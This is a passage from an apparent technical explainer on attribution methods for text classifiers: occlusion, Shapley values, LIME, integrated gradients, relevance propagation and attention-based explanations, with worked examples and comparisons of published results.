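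Occlusion gives a word full credit for every joint effect it is part of, because removing the word removes all of them. For "missed", that gives −1.0 + 2.2 − 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.2. Shapley values divide each joint effect equally among the words involved, so "missed" gets −1.0 + 1.1 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.3. This includes only half of its positive joint effect with "never" but all of its own negative effect. The occlusion scores add up to 7.0 because they count the joint effect of each pair twice and that of the three words three times.

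Equal division is a convention, and a reader may reasonably think that "never" deserves more than half the credit for turning "missed" into praise. Shapley values also don't predict the effect of an edit. Subtracting the 1.3 for "never" from 2.0 suggests that the reference would score 0.7 without the word, but it scores −1.6. Occlusion, or simply deleting the word, is a better way to measure that effect. Shapley values are more informative than occlusion when evidence is redundant, since "brilliant" and "moving" get 1 each instead of 0.

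### When there are too many combinations

Computing exact Shapley values for a text of n words requires scoring all 2ⁿ combinations of those words. A three-word text has eight combinations. At a hundred combinations a second, a twenty-word text, with about a million, would take three hours, and a thirty-word text, with about a billion, would take four months. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample of the combinations.

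One approach samples orders at random and averages each word's effect over them. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead samples combinations of words and fits a linear model to their scores. The model predicts a combination's score by adding one coefficient for each word it contains to the score of the empty text. The coefficients must add up to the difference between the scores of the full and empty texts. Each combination of s words has a weight of (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where n is the number of words in the text and C(n, s) is the number of combinations of size s. With these weights, a fit to all the combinations returns the exact Shapley values. For the three-word example, every combination of one or two words has a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives 1.3, 0.3 and 0.4. In a text of twenty words, a version with one word left has almost 50,000 times the weight of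 a version with ten.

The estimates can be poor when the sample is small. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) applied KernelSHAP repeatedly to the same fine-tuned BERT classifier and the same restaurant reviews, changing only the random seed that selects the combinations. With 200 samples per review, the token rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 0.16, and their top five tokens had about one in common. The correlation was 0.37 with 2,000 samples, which took 33 seconds per review, and 0.63 with 8,000, which took two minutes. Longer texts had less stable rankings.

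Sampling orders was more stable on the reviews. With 25 orders the correlation was 0.84, but each explanation took about three minutes because every order requires a query for each token. On a dataset of sentence pairs, 25 orders and 8,000 KernelSHAP samples were about equally stable (0.75 and 0.76), and KernelSHAP was faster. KernelSHAP may therefore not be efficient on long texts.

This randomness affects explanations of even a single finished classifier, so it is separate from the effect of training seeds, which made explanations differ between equivalent models. Anyone comparing KernelSHAP explanations of two models may mistake it for a difference between them. The remedy is to run the method several times and increase the sample until the top words stop changing. Poché and colleagues give 10 to 100 runs of the model as typical for the explanations on their demonstration website. That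 can be enough for their seven-word sentence about Interpreto, which has only 128 combinations of words, but it is very few for a page of text.

Yang and colleagues propose training a second model to predict the Shapley values directly from the text. This model takes less than 50 milliseconds per explanation and always gives the same answer for the same text, even when that answer is wrong. However, each new classifier needs its own set of training explanations. They found 5,000 sufficient, which at three minutes each would take more than ten days to compute on one graphics card.

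### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also fits a linear model to altered versions of the text, but gives more weight to versions close to the original. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the following procedure for text:

1. Create many versions of the text, each with a random number of randomly chosen words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every version and record its score.
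3. Weight each version by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ is a width that the user sets.
4. Select a limited number of words, and fit a linear model that predicts the score from their presence or absence. The coefficients are the attributions.

For text, D is the cosine distance. If a version keeps k of n words, the distance is 1 − √(k/n), so the weight depends only on how many words are missing, as *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) points out. Removing "never" and removing "the" therefore count as equally small changes. The usual software also treats all occurrences of a word as one unit, so a word used once in praise and once in criticism gets a single number.

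Three words give only eight versions of the text, so there is no need to sample. Suppose the full text has a weight of 1, each two-word version 0.75, each one-word version 0.25 and the empty text 0. Fitting the linear model to the table then gives 2.2 for "never", 1.0 for "missed" and 0.6 for "deadlines". The order is the same as with occlusion, because versions with only one word missing dominate the fit. If all eight versions have equal weight, as with a very large σ, the coefficients become 1.15, 0.15 and 0.25, so "deadlines" ranks above "missed" even though the classifier and the text are the same.

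| Method | never | missed | deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| LIME, nearby versions weighted more | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The width matters, and no value is right for every text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* gives the default as 25, on a scale where distance runs from 0 to 100. Lundberg and Lee object that such settings are heuristic and that LIME loses local accuracy or consistency as a result. In the first of the two fits, for example, the linear model predicts 1.45 for the full phrase, but the classifier's score is 2.0.

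Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not be faithful if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled versions and showing the result to the user. In the example, the fit that favours nearby versions accounts for about two thirds of the weighted variation in the scores, and the fit with equal weights for only one third. A low figure is a sign that the words interact too strongly for a list of separate contributions to describe their effect accurately.

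They also call LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the samples, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. As with KernelSHAP, repeating the explanation with another seed is an easy way to check how much the sampling affects it.

Despite these weaknesses, LIME can help reveal likely shortcuts, as an example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. The researchers then confirmed that the training data contained such a shortcut, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages and 99% of those were about atheism.

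### Choosing between them

Occlusion is the best choice when the question concerns one particular word or sentence, or when queries are expensive. It is the only one of the three whose numbers can be checked by making a single edit. Shapley values suit cases where the contributions have to add up to the score, or where several passages say the same thing, provided that there are few enough units to compute the values exactly or enough queries to estimate them well. LIME is useful when a long text needs a short list of influential words and the user can report the quality of the fit. (LIME and KernelSHAP both give a developer who wants to hide a cue an opening, because they question the classifier mainly on artificial texts.)

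None of the three is designed to find the best set of words. In the example, the two words with the highest Shapley values, "never" and "deadlines", together score −0.2, while "never missed" scores 0.8. To find a few words that are enough to keep the decision, it is better to test sets of words directly.

Hase, Xie and Bansal compared the two approaches in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), allowing about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. They kept only LIME's highest-ranked words and measured how much confidence the classifier lost. Trying random sets of the same size and keeping the best one beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons, and a search that improved the sets step by step did better still. The searches did better partly because they optimised the same measure used to evaluate them, which is also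 the reason to use a search when the goal is to find the best set of words.

### What takes the place of a removed word

Deleting a word shortens the text and moves the remaining words together. To keep the word's place, the software can instead replace it with a special token for unknown words, padding or masked words, or with another word generated by a language model. It can also set the word's vector to zero or prevent the other tokens from attending to it.

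These choices change the attributions even when the rest of the method stays the same. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a sentiment classifier rated positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890, a drop of 1.75 in log-odds, which is large for a comma. Replacing it with the word "a" lowered the probability only to 0.977.

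Kim and colleagues argue that the padding caused much of the drop, since the classifier was not trained on padded texts. So they use BERT to predict which words could fill the gap, run the classifier with each likely word, and average the results, weighted by BERT's probabilities. In "clearly not great fun", the classifier's probability falls to 0.457, but this hardly affects the average because BERT gives "not" a low probability there. Across 500 explanations, words that people tagged as neutral got an average attribution of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding.

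In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020), Harbecke and Alt developed a similar method and compared it with deletion. On three tasks, the average correlation between the two sets of attributions ranged from 0.25 to 0.60. For example, in the film review phrase "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only the methods that substituted other words gave "forced" a high attribution. The phrase still sounds negative without "forced", but the classifier often classified the phrase as positive when the word was replaced with substitutes such as "warm" and "beautiful".

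Both results are defensible, because deletion compares "forced" with no word at all, and substitution compares it with words a reviewer might have written instead. The same applies to "never" in "never missed deadlines". Suppose a language model assigns equal probability to "often" and "rarely" as replacements for "never", and the classifier gives "often missed deadlines" −2.4 and "rarely missed deadlines" 1.6. The average is −0.4, so substitution gives "never" 2.4, whereas deletion gave it 3.6.

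Substitution fails when the language model can guess the original word. If it gives "never" a probability of 90% and the other two words 5% each, the average rises to 1.76 and the attribution falls to 0.24, although the classifier depends on the word as much as before. Pham and colleagues found this pattern in real explanations. In a film review that contains "a good stepping stone", BERT predicts "stepping" with a probability of 0.979, so the word's attribution is close to zero. The attribution stayed close to zero when they replaced the weights of the classifier's final layer with random ones, which suggests that it reflected how predictable the word was more than how the classifier behaved.

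The researchers found no evidence that replacing one word at a time with BERT's suggestions worked better than deletion. In one test, they removed the 10% of words with the highest attributions from all the texts and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell to 74.6% when the attributions came from deletion and to 76.2% when they came from BERT's substitutes, so deletion had found slightly more useful words. LIME, however, removes about half of the words in an average version of a text. Filling those gaps with BERT's suggestions consistently improved LIME's results in tests that involved retraining, but not its agreement with words that people had highlighted. Natural substitutes seem to help more when a large part of the text is missing.

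Hase and colleagues compared the replacements without computing attributions. They randomly hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and measured the loss of accuracy, assuming that a smaller loss means a less disruptive replacement. Accuracy fell least when they blocked attention or inserted the mask token. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.5 percentage points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token, and RoBERTa's was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention. Averaging over a language model's suggestions was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. This last result is hard to interpret because the suggested words add new content, and a fluent but wrong word can mislead a classifier more than a blank can.

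The differences almost disappeared when Hase and colleagues trained the classifiers on partly hidden texts alongside the normal ones. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. A developer can do this before putting a classifier into use, but someone explaining a past decision has to work with the classifier that made it. For such classifiers, Hase and colleagues recommend blocking attention or using the mask token.

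Implementations of the same attribution method can remove words in different ways. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by averaging over inputs that are likely given the remaining words, which resembles substitution. Yang and colleagues compute SHAP values by replacing words with padding, while *More Than Words* uses the token for unknown words. LIME implementations also vary. Hase and colleagues describe deletion as common, while *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes replacement with the unknown token. Reports of an explanation should therefore state how words were removed as well as which method was used.

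### Phrases and interactions

"Missed" has a positive attribution in every row of the comparison, though on its own it lowers the score by 1.0. Colouring the word cannot show that it counts in the applicant's favour only because of "never".

Treating "never missed" as one unit avoids this problem. The table then has four relevant rows: the empty text scores 0, "never missed" 0.8, "deadlines" 0.2 and the full phrase 2.0. The Shapley value of "never missed" is 1.3, the average of its effect when added first (0.8) and when added second (1.8). "Deadlines" gets the remaining 0.7.

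Adding up the values of single words gives a different result, 1.3 + 0.3 = 1.6 for "never missed" and 0.4 for "deadlines". The total is the same, but single-word values give "never missed" two of the three shares of the words' joint effect, while treating the phrase as one unit splits that effect between two units. Occlusion changes even more. Removing "never missed" lowers the score by 1.8, only half as much as removing "never" alone, because it leaves the harmless word "deadlines" instead of the complaint "missed deadlines".

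The choice of phrase also affects the result. If "missed deadlines" is the unit, it gets 0.4 and "never" gets 1.6. Both groupings are grammatically reasonable. An analyst who tries several groupings and reports only the most convincing one can make the classifier look more sensible than it is, so it is safer to choose the units before computing the attributions.

Alternatively, the units can be chosen using the scores. The interaction between two words is the score with both, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. For "never" and "missed", it is 2.2 without "deadlines" in the text and 4.0 with it, or 3.1 on average. For "missed" and "deadlines", it is −0.8 without "never" and 1.0 with it, or 0.1 on average. This average is close to zero because the interaction changes sign. The two words reinforce each other's negative effect in a complaint and each other's positive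 effect in praise.

Hierarchical attribution uses such interactions to build phrases. It starts with single words, joins the neighbours that interact most strongly, calculates an attribution for the new phrase, and continues until the whole text is one unit. In the example, it would first join "never" and "missed", giving 1.3 and 0.7 at the second level and 2.0 at the top. The reader gets a tree of phrases instead of one row of coloured words, and can see at which level the praise appears. However, the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the length of the text, reaching 19,900 for 200 words. Even the 199 neighbouring pairs each require scores in several contexts, so practical versions have to limit the contexts they examine.

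Kim and colleagues extend their substitution method to phrases of two or more tokens. BERT fills one gap, then predicts the next with the first substitute in place. This keeps the replacements consistent with one another, but the number of combinations multiplies with each additional token.

### Sentences as units

Sentences are a practical unit for longer texts because software can identify them automatically and there are few of them. Besides comparing equivalent models, *More Than Words* examined repeated explanations of a single model. It used four encoders on each of three datasets: film reviews, medical abstracts, and Wikipedia articles with a promotional or neutral tone. The researchers computed SHAP attributions ten times per text and measured how much the top quarter of units overlapped between runs. In all twelve combinations of dataset and encoder, the overlap was 12 to 67 percentage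 points higher for sentences.

Much of this gain probably comes from having fewer combinations to test. The study allowed 2,048 queries plus two for each unit, which is enough to cover all 1,024 combinations for a review of ten sentences, but far too few for the same review split into 200 tokens. The gain depends on removing whole sentences. When the researchers computed token attributions first and added them up by sentence, the sentence results often varied more between runs than the token results did.

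In ten of twelve comparisons, sentence attributions also distinguished better than token attributions between a trained classifier and one with random layers on top of the same encoder. But all four cases in which token attributions were more stable between equivalent models came from the Wikipedia articles. The study doesn't establish why, but promotional tone may depend on individual words scattered across an article. In that case, no sentence stands out, and small differences between models change the ranking.

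The researchers also asked paid online workers to classify texts with no highlights, with highlighted words or with highlighted sentences. On film reviews, the workers were right 87% of the time without highlights, 80% with words and 84% with sentences. On Wikipedia articles, the figures were 62%, 61% and 65%. The paper concludes that people do significantly better with sentences than with words, but its accuracy tests do not support this. The p-values for the two comparisons were 0.03 and 0.10, both above the threshold of 0.017 set after correcting for multiple comparisons. On the film reviews, where the three conditions differed significantly overall, the workers did best without highlights.

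## Tracing the score back through the network

Anyone who has a classifier's weights can trace its score back through the layers to the words. This leaves the text intact and usually takes far fewer runs of the model than removing words does, but the result depends on other choices, such as the baseline or the rule for dividing credit inside a layer.

### Gradients

A word can't change by a small amount, so software calculates the gradient of the score with respect to the vector that represents each token at the model's input. In the smaller BERT model, the gradient has 768 numbers per token, each measuring how fast the score would change if one coordinate of the vector changed slightly. A single backward pass from the output to the input, the same operation used in training, produces the numbers for every token. Poché and colleagues describe gradients as the limit of infinitely small perturbations,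 which makes them closely related to removal methods.

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a token, but not how much the token contributed. Gradient times input therefore multiplies each coordinate's gradient by its value. For logistic regression this gives exactly the product of weight and count, so Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a reasonable starting point for networks. In a network, the gradient describes only how the score responds to small changes around the actual text, but multiplying it by the input assumes that the score would keep changing at the same rate until the input reached zero.

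The assumption fails where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

### From vectors to words

The 768 products for a token still have to be reduced to one number. Adding them up gives a signed attribution, while taking the length of the gradient vector gives an unsigned measure of sensitivity. The two can differ sharply. Suppose a token has the vector (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 0.8). The products are 1.0 and −0.8, so the sum is only 0.2, but the gradient's length is 0.94. A heat map based on the sum would leave the token almost uncoloured, and one based on the length might make it the darkest in the text.

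Attributions for word pieces must also be combined into one value per word. If "Kr" gets 0.6 and "usty" gets −0.2, then "Krusty" gets 0.4 by adding, 0.2 by averaging and 0.6 by taking the maximum. Only adding keeps the total unchanged, so it suits methods whose attributions must sum to the score. Taking the maximum favours words with many pieces, because each piece is another chance of a high value. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses the maximum to compare attributions with words that people marked. Tokenizers often split names and rare words into several pieces, so the way the values are combined can determine whether a person's name appears important.

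### Two cues, either of which is enough

In the earlier film review, "brilliant" or "moving" alone is enough for the highest score. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 when the respective words are present and 0 when they are absent, the score is f = min(1, x₁ + x₂).

With both words present, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. Removing both would lower the score to 0. But changing either input slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are 0, and so is gradient times input. Occlusion also gives 0 to both words, as before.

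Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids this by starting from a baseline and moving to the actual input in a straight line, collecting the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The path from the baseline (0, 0) passes through the points (α, α), where the score is min(1, 2α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each word gets an attribution of 0.5.

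If the baseline is instead (1, 0), which already contains "brilliant", that word gets 0 because its input doesn't change along the path. "Moving" also gets 0, because the score is at its maximum from the start.

| Method | brilliant | moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
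| Integrated gradients from (0.5, 0) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

All these figures are correct. The zeros from (1, 0) explain why the review scores no higher than one that says only "brilliant", and the halves from (0, 0) explain why it scores higher than one that says neither word. In the last row, the trace of "brilliant" in the baseline alone makes "moving" look twice as important.

Integrated gradients alone do not show whether the score depends on both words or needs only one. The function (x₁ + x₂) / 2 also gives each word 0.5, but deleting one word halves its score, whereas in the previous example the score stays the same. Comparing integrated gradients with occlusion separates the two cases, because a word with a large integrated gradient and no occlusion effect probably has a backup elsewhere in the text. This matters when a classifier rejects an application that contains two sufficient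 grounds for rejection. Occlusion would attribute the rejection to neither passage, and an applicant who fixed only one of them would be rejected again.

### What integrated gradients guarantee

The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the scores of the text and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. They also require that networks with identical outputs get identical attributions, which they call implementation invariance. Gradients satisfy this requirement because they depend only on the function the network computes.

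A straight line is only one of many possible paths from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a proof that path-based methods are the only ones that always satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and two further conditions: an input the function doesn't depend on gets zero attribution, and the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. They also prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally.

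Other methods are also defensible despite the proof, because attributions can be averaged over several paths. Shapley values do this, with one path for each order of the inputs. For min(x₁, x₂) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value along the straight line between them, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

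Software replaces the integral with an average over a number of points. With five evenly spaced points (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), the two-word example gives each word 0.4, for a total of 0.8 instead of 1. With 101 points, each word gets 0.495. Completeness therefore provides a check, because a total that clearly differs from f(x) − f(x′) means the calculation needs more points. A correct total rules out only this numerical error, since any division of the same sum would pass the check. Sundararajan and colleagues give 20 to 300 as the usual number of gradient calculations.

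### Choosing a baseline for text

A black picture is an obvious baseline for images. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest vectors of zeros for text, though padding, the mask token or a real text from another class can also be used. They recommend checking that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the output.

A fine-tuned classifier may not give the baseline a score near zero. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives a comment log-odds of 2 and the baseline log-odds of −4. The attributions add up to 6 and explain the rise from −4 to 2, though a moderator may only want to know why the comment passed a threshold at 0. If the baseline had log-odds of 1.5, the attributions would add up to only 0.5, and most of the comment's score would be unexplained. Anyone who publishes integrated gradients should therefore also report the baseline's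 score.

The baseline also determines which parts of the input can't get credit, because the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero wherever the text and the baseline are the same. If the baseline is a real text with a full stop in the same place, the full stop gets no credit. BERT's input vectors encode each token's position as well as its identity. Setting the whole vector to zero removes both, but setting only the word embedding to zero keeps the position, so two programs described as using a zero baseline may give different results.

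Most points on the path don't correspond to any text. Halfway from zero to the vector for "thrilled", there is usually no word, and nothing in training determined how the classifier should react there. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar concern about Shapley values, which use mixtures of input and baseline that may be very different from the training data. For text, this concern also applies to their own method. Repeating the calculation with two or three baselines at least shows which words stay important.

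### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts with the score for one class and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer. Each unit passes the relevance it received to its inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed. The central condition, called conservation, is that the relevance in every layer must add up to the same total. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) explains that the method was originally used to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision.

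Suppose a unit adds contributions of 3 and −1 to get 2, and has received a relevance of 4 from the layer above. The inputs contributed 3/2 and −1/2 of the unit's value, so they get 6 and −2, which again add up to 4. The general rule for such a layer is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ

where xᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to unit j, zⱼ is the sum of all the contributions to that unit, and ε is a small number with the same sign as zⱼ. Without ε, contributions that nearly cancel produce enormous values. If a unit with a relevance of 1 adds 3 and −2.9, its inputs get 30 and −29. With ε = 0.1 they get 15 and −14.5, but then half of the relevance disappears, so ε has to be small compared with the sum.

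An activation function that transforms each number separately passes its relevance back unchanged. Software can apply these rules in one backward pass by multiplying the input by a modified gradient, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does.

### Why attention and normalization need special rules

The proportional rule works for sums, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text. Suppose one token attends to another with a weight of 0.8 and a value of 1.5, giving a product of 1.2. If either factor were zero, the product would be zero, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them.

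CP-LRP, a 2022 version of LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. This is simple, but it gives a word such as "not" no relevance for changing what other tokens attend to. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance equally between the values and the attention weights. The weights' half continues back through softmax to the queries and keys that produced them.

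Softmax is also difficult because its output isn't zero when its input is. If the inputs for four tokens are all zero, each token gets a weight of 0.25. Achtibat and colleagues therefore assign part of the relevance to a constant term, so that the tokens don't get credit for attention that would have existed anyway.

Normalization layers rescale each token's vector to a standard spread. Doubling every number in the vector leaves the result practically unchanged, so multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient gives a total close to zero, and almost all the relevance is lost. Achtibat and colleagues put the loss at 99% for common settings. They follow CP-LRP in treating the divisor used for rescaling as a constant, which preserves the relevance, and they also derive this shortcut mathematically.

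Early work on transformers used only parts of the procedure. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* traced the score back only as far as the attention heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer), because its aim was to find which heads mattered. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations also left out the small networks that follow attention in each layer.

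Chefer, Gur and Wolf developed two hybrids in 2021. According to Achtibat and colleagues, the earlier one weights each layer's attention by a combination of gradients and relevance, then multiplies the results through the layers. The later one dropped the relevance and kept only positive products of attention and gradient, which made its explanations more faithful in tests. But the later method can't show evidence against a class, so it is a poor choice for explaining a close decision.

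Writing rules for every new architecture is laborious. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies rules to the individual operations that software already records for calculating gradients. The program goes backward through this record and processes each operation only after all the relevance from later operations has arrived.

### How well relevance propagation works

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods on IMDB film reviews classified by Llama 2, a generative model with seven billion parameters. They removed tokens from the least to the most important, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. This area is large for a good ranking and about zero for a random one. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how closely the attributions for fine-tuned BERT classifiers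 correlated with those from occlusion, using IMDB reviews and SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews.

| Method | Area, Llama 2 on IMDB | Correlation with occlusion, BERT on SST | Correlation with occlusion, BERT on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
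| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Gradient times input did little better than chance on Llama 2, which Achtibat et al. put down to noisy gradients in deep networks. Relevance propagation did best in both studies, but the better version differed between them. You et al. switched off AttnLRP's softmax rule in one BERT layer at a time and found the largest gains in the middle and later layers, so they consider that rule a major source of error.

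Occlusion is a questionable standard, though. In the two-word example, it scores both words 0, so a method that correctly reflected their joint importance would look wrong. Deletion tests by You and colleagues suggest that this happens in real reviews. On IMDB, the area between the curves was 3.14 when they ranked tokens by occlusion, 6.36 with AttnLRP and 6.75 with CP-LRP. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one word and is a worse guide to removing many, especially in long reviews that express the same verdict repeatedly. This limitation may partly explain the near-zero correlations for integrated gradients, but that method also did badly in the IMDB deletion test (−0.72).

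Relevance propagation also lacks implementation invariance. You et al. show this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, dividing relevance equally at every multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. In a small image classifier with a simplified form of attention, changing the order of multiplication left the outputs unchanged, but the two sets of AttnLRP attributions had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical results for both orders, though its attributions correlated negatively with those from occlusion (−0.37). A standard transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, so the same test can't be applied directly, and the size of the problem in BERT is unknown.

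### Are attention weights an explanation?

Attention weights are tempting as explanations because the model already computes them and they seem to show which words affected its decision. The simplest method averages the weights in the last layer and colours each word by its average weight.

An attention weight shows how much one token draws from another, but the effect also depends on the value it draws. If "the" has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, it contributes 0.08. If "dreadful" has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 3, it contributes 0.6. A map of the weights would highlight "the" even though "dreadful" contributes more.

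Two papers from 2019 argued against treating attention weights as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effects of removing words, and that very different weights could produce almost the same prediction. For example, if "brilliant" and "moving" have the same value, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.1 and 0.9. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith set the largest weights to zero and found that the decision often stayed the same.

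Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that a second set of attention weights with the same prediction shows that the explanation isn't unique, but doesn't make the first set false. They also objected that attention weights can't be swapped freely, because training adjusts them together with the rest of the model. Whether attention counts as an explanation then depends on whether the user wants one possible account of the decision or the only one.

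The reply is less convincing for BERT classifiers because the debate began with older networks that had a single attention layer, while the smaller BERT model has twelve layers with twelve heads each. You et al. add that transformers can perform surprisingly well even with fixed attention patterns that ignore the text, so much of the relevant information must be in the values and the later steps.

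Attention rollout is meant to account for the layers by multiplying their attention matrices together. The earlier example, in which two tokens exchange 20% of their content in each layer, is in effect a rollout. After twelve layers, it gives the two tokens almost equal shares, regardless of what the tokens are. Rollout still leaves out the value vectors and the small feed-forward networks in each layer.

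Attention weights also don't show which class a word supports. In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) used each method to explain two classes for the same text and compared the rankings. For raw attention and rollout, the rank correlation was 1.00 on all four of their main datasets. Because these methods rank the words the same way for both classes, they can't explain why a model chose, for example, "toxic" over "acceptable".

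### Combining attention with gradients

Gradients can make an attribution specific to a class. One method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. Others use activations, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. AttCAT, from 2022, multiplies each coordinate of a token's activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that coordinate, adds up the products and weights the sum by attention.

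Han and colleagues argue that activations also contain information unrelated to the class, and that AttCAT therefore misses words such as "slow" in the negative review "It is very slow." Their method, Contrast-CAT, compares the text with reference texts, which are training texts for which the classifier gives the class a probability below 0.001. For this review, they include "Exhilarating, funny and fun." For each token and layer, the method subtracts the reference activation from the actual one, multiplies the difference by the gradient, adds up the coordinates and weights the sum by attention. It then adds the results across layers to get one number per token.

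The method repeats this with 30 reference texts, which gives 30 maps. It then deletes the highest-ranked tokens of each map one by one, keeps the maps whose deletions lower the classifier's probability most, and averages them.

Han and colleagues tested Contrast-CAT on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama 2, using reviews from Amazon, Yelp and IMDB, sentences from SST-2 and news from AG News. On BERT, they compared it with eleven other methods by removing the highest-ranked tokens and measuring the drop in probability, so a higher score is better. Contrast-CAT scored 0.654 on SST-2 and 0.738 on IMDB, while the next best methods scored 0.463 and 0.644. Across the four main datasets, its score was on average 1.30 times the runner-up's.

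The step that selects maps weakens this comparison, because it uses nearly the same deletion test as the final evaluation and the other methods had no similar step for keeping their best attempts. With the selection, Contrast-CAT averaged 0.696 over the four datasets. Without it, the average was 0.556, only slightly above the 0.534 of TIS, a method that masks groups of tokens.

The product of attention and its gradient seemed to do very badly. Removing its highest-ranked tokens gave a score of only 0.109 on SST-2, but removing its lowest-ranked ones gave 0.681. This suggests that the implementation reversed the sign, which could happen if it used the gradient of the training error instead of the gradient of the class score. With its ranking reversed, this much simpler method averages 0.689 over the four datasets, practically the same as Contrast-CAT. AttCAT shows a similar reversal for GPT-2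 on IMDB (0.043 and 0.679), so the large advantages reported for GPT-2 are also doubtful.

The experiment with reference texts is more convincing, and its lesson applies to choosing baselines in general. When Han and colleagues took references from the same class as the text, the score on SST-2 fell from 0.654 to 0.089. With random references, it was 0.433. Comparing a text with others that contain similar evidence hides that evidence, as the baseline (1, 0) did in the two-word example.

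### Learning attributions from attention

Mihaila uses a small network, ExpNet, to learn which attention patterns indicate an important token. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 numbers from the last layer of a BERT classifier. These are the attention from the classification token to that token, and the attention back, in each of the twelve heads. ExpNet has one hidden layer of 16 units and returns a probability that the token is important.

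ExpNet learns from words that people or another model marked as reasons for the label. The experiments used film review sentences from SST-2, sentences with grammatical errors from CoLA, and hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training sentences for SST-2 and CoLA, and people marked the HateXplain posts and all the test sets. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on the third, using F1 to measure how well the words it highlighted matched those people had marked.

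| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of twelve established methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

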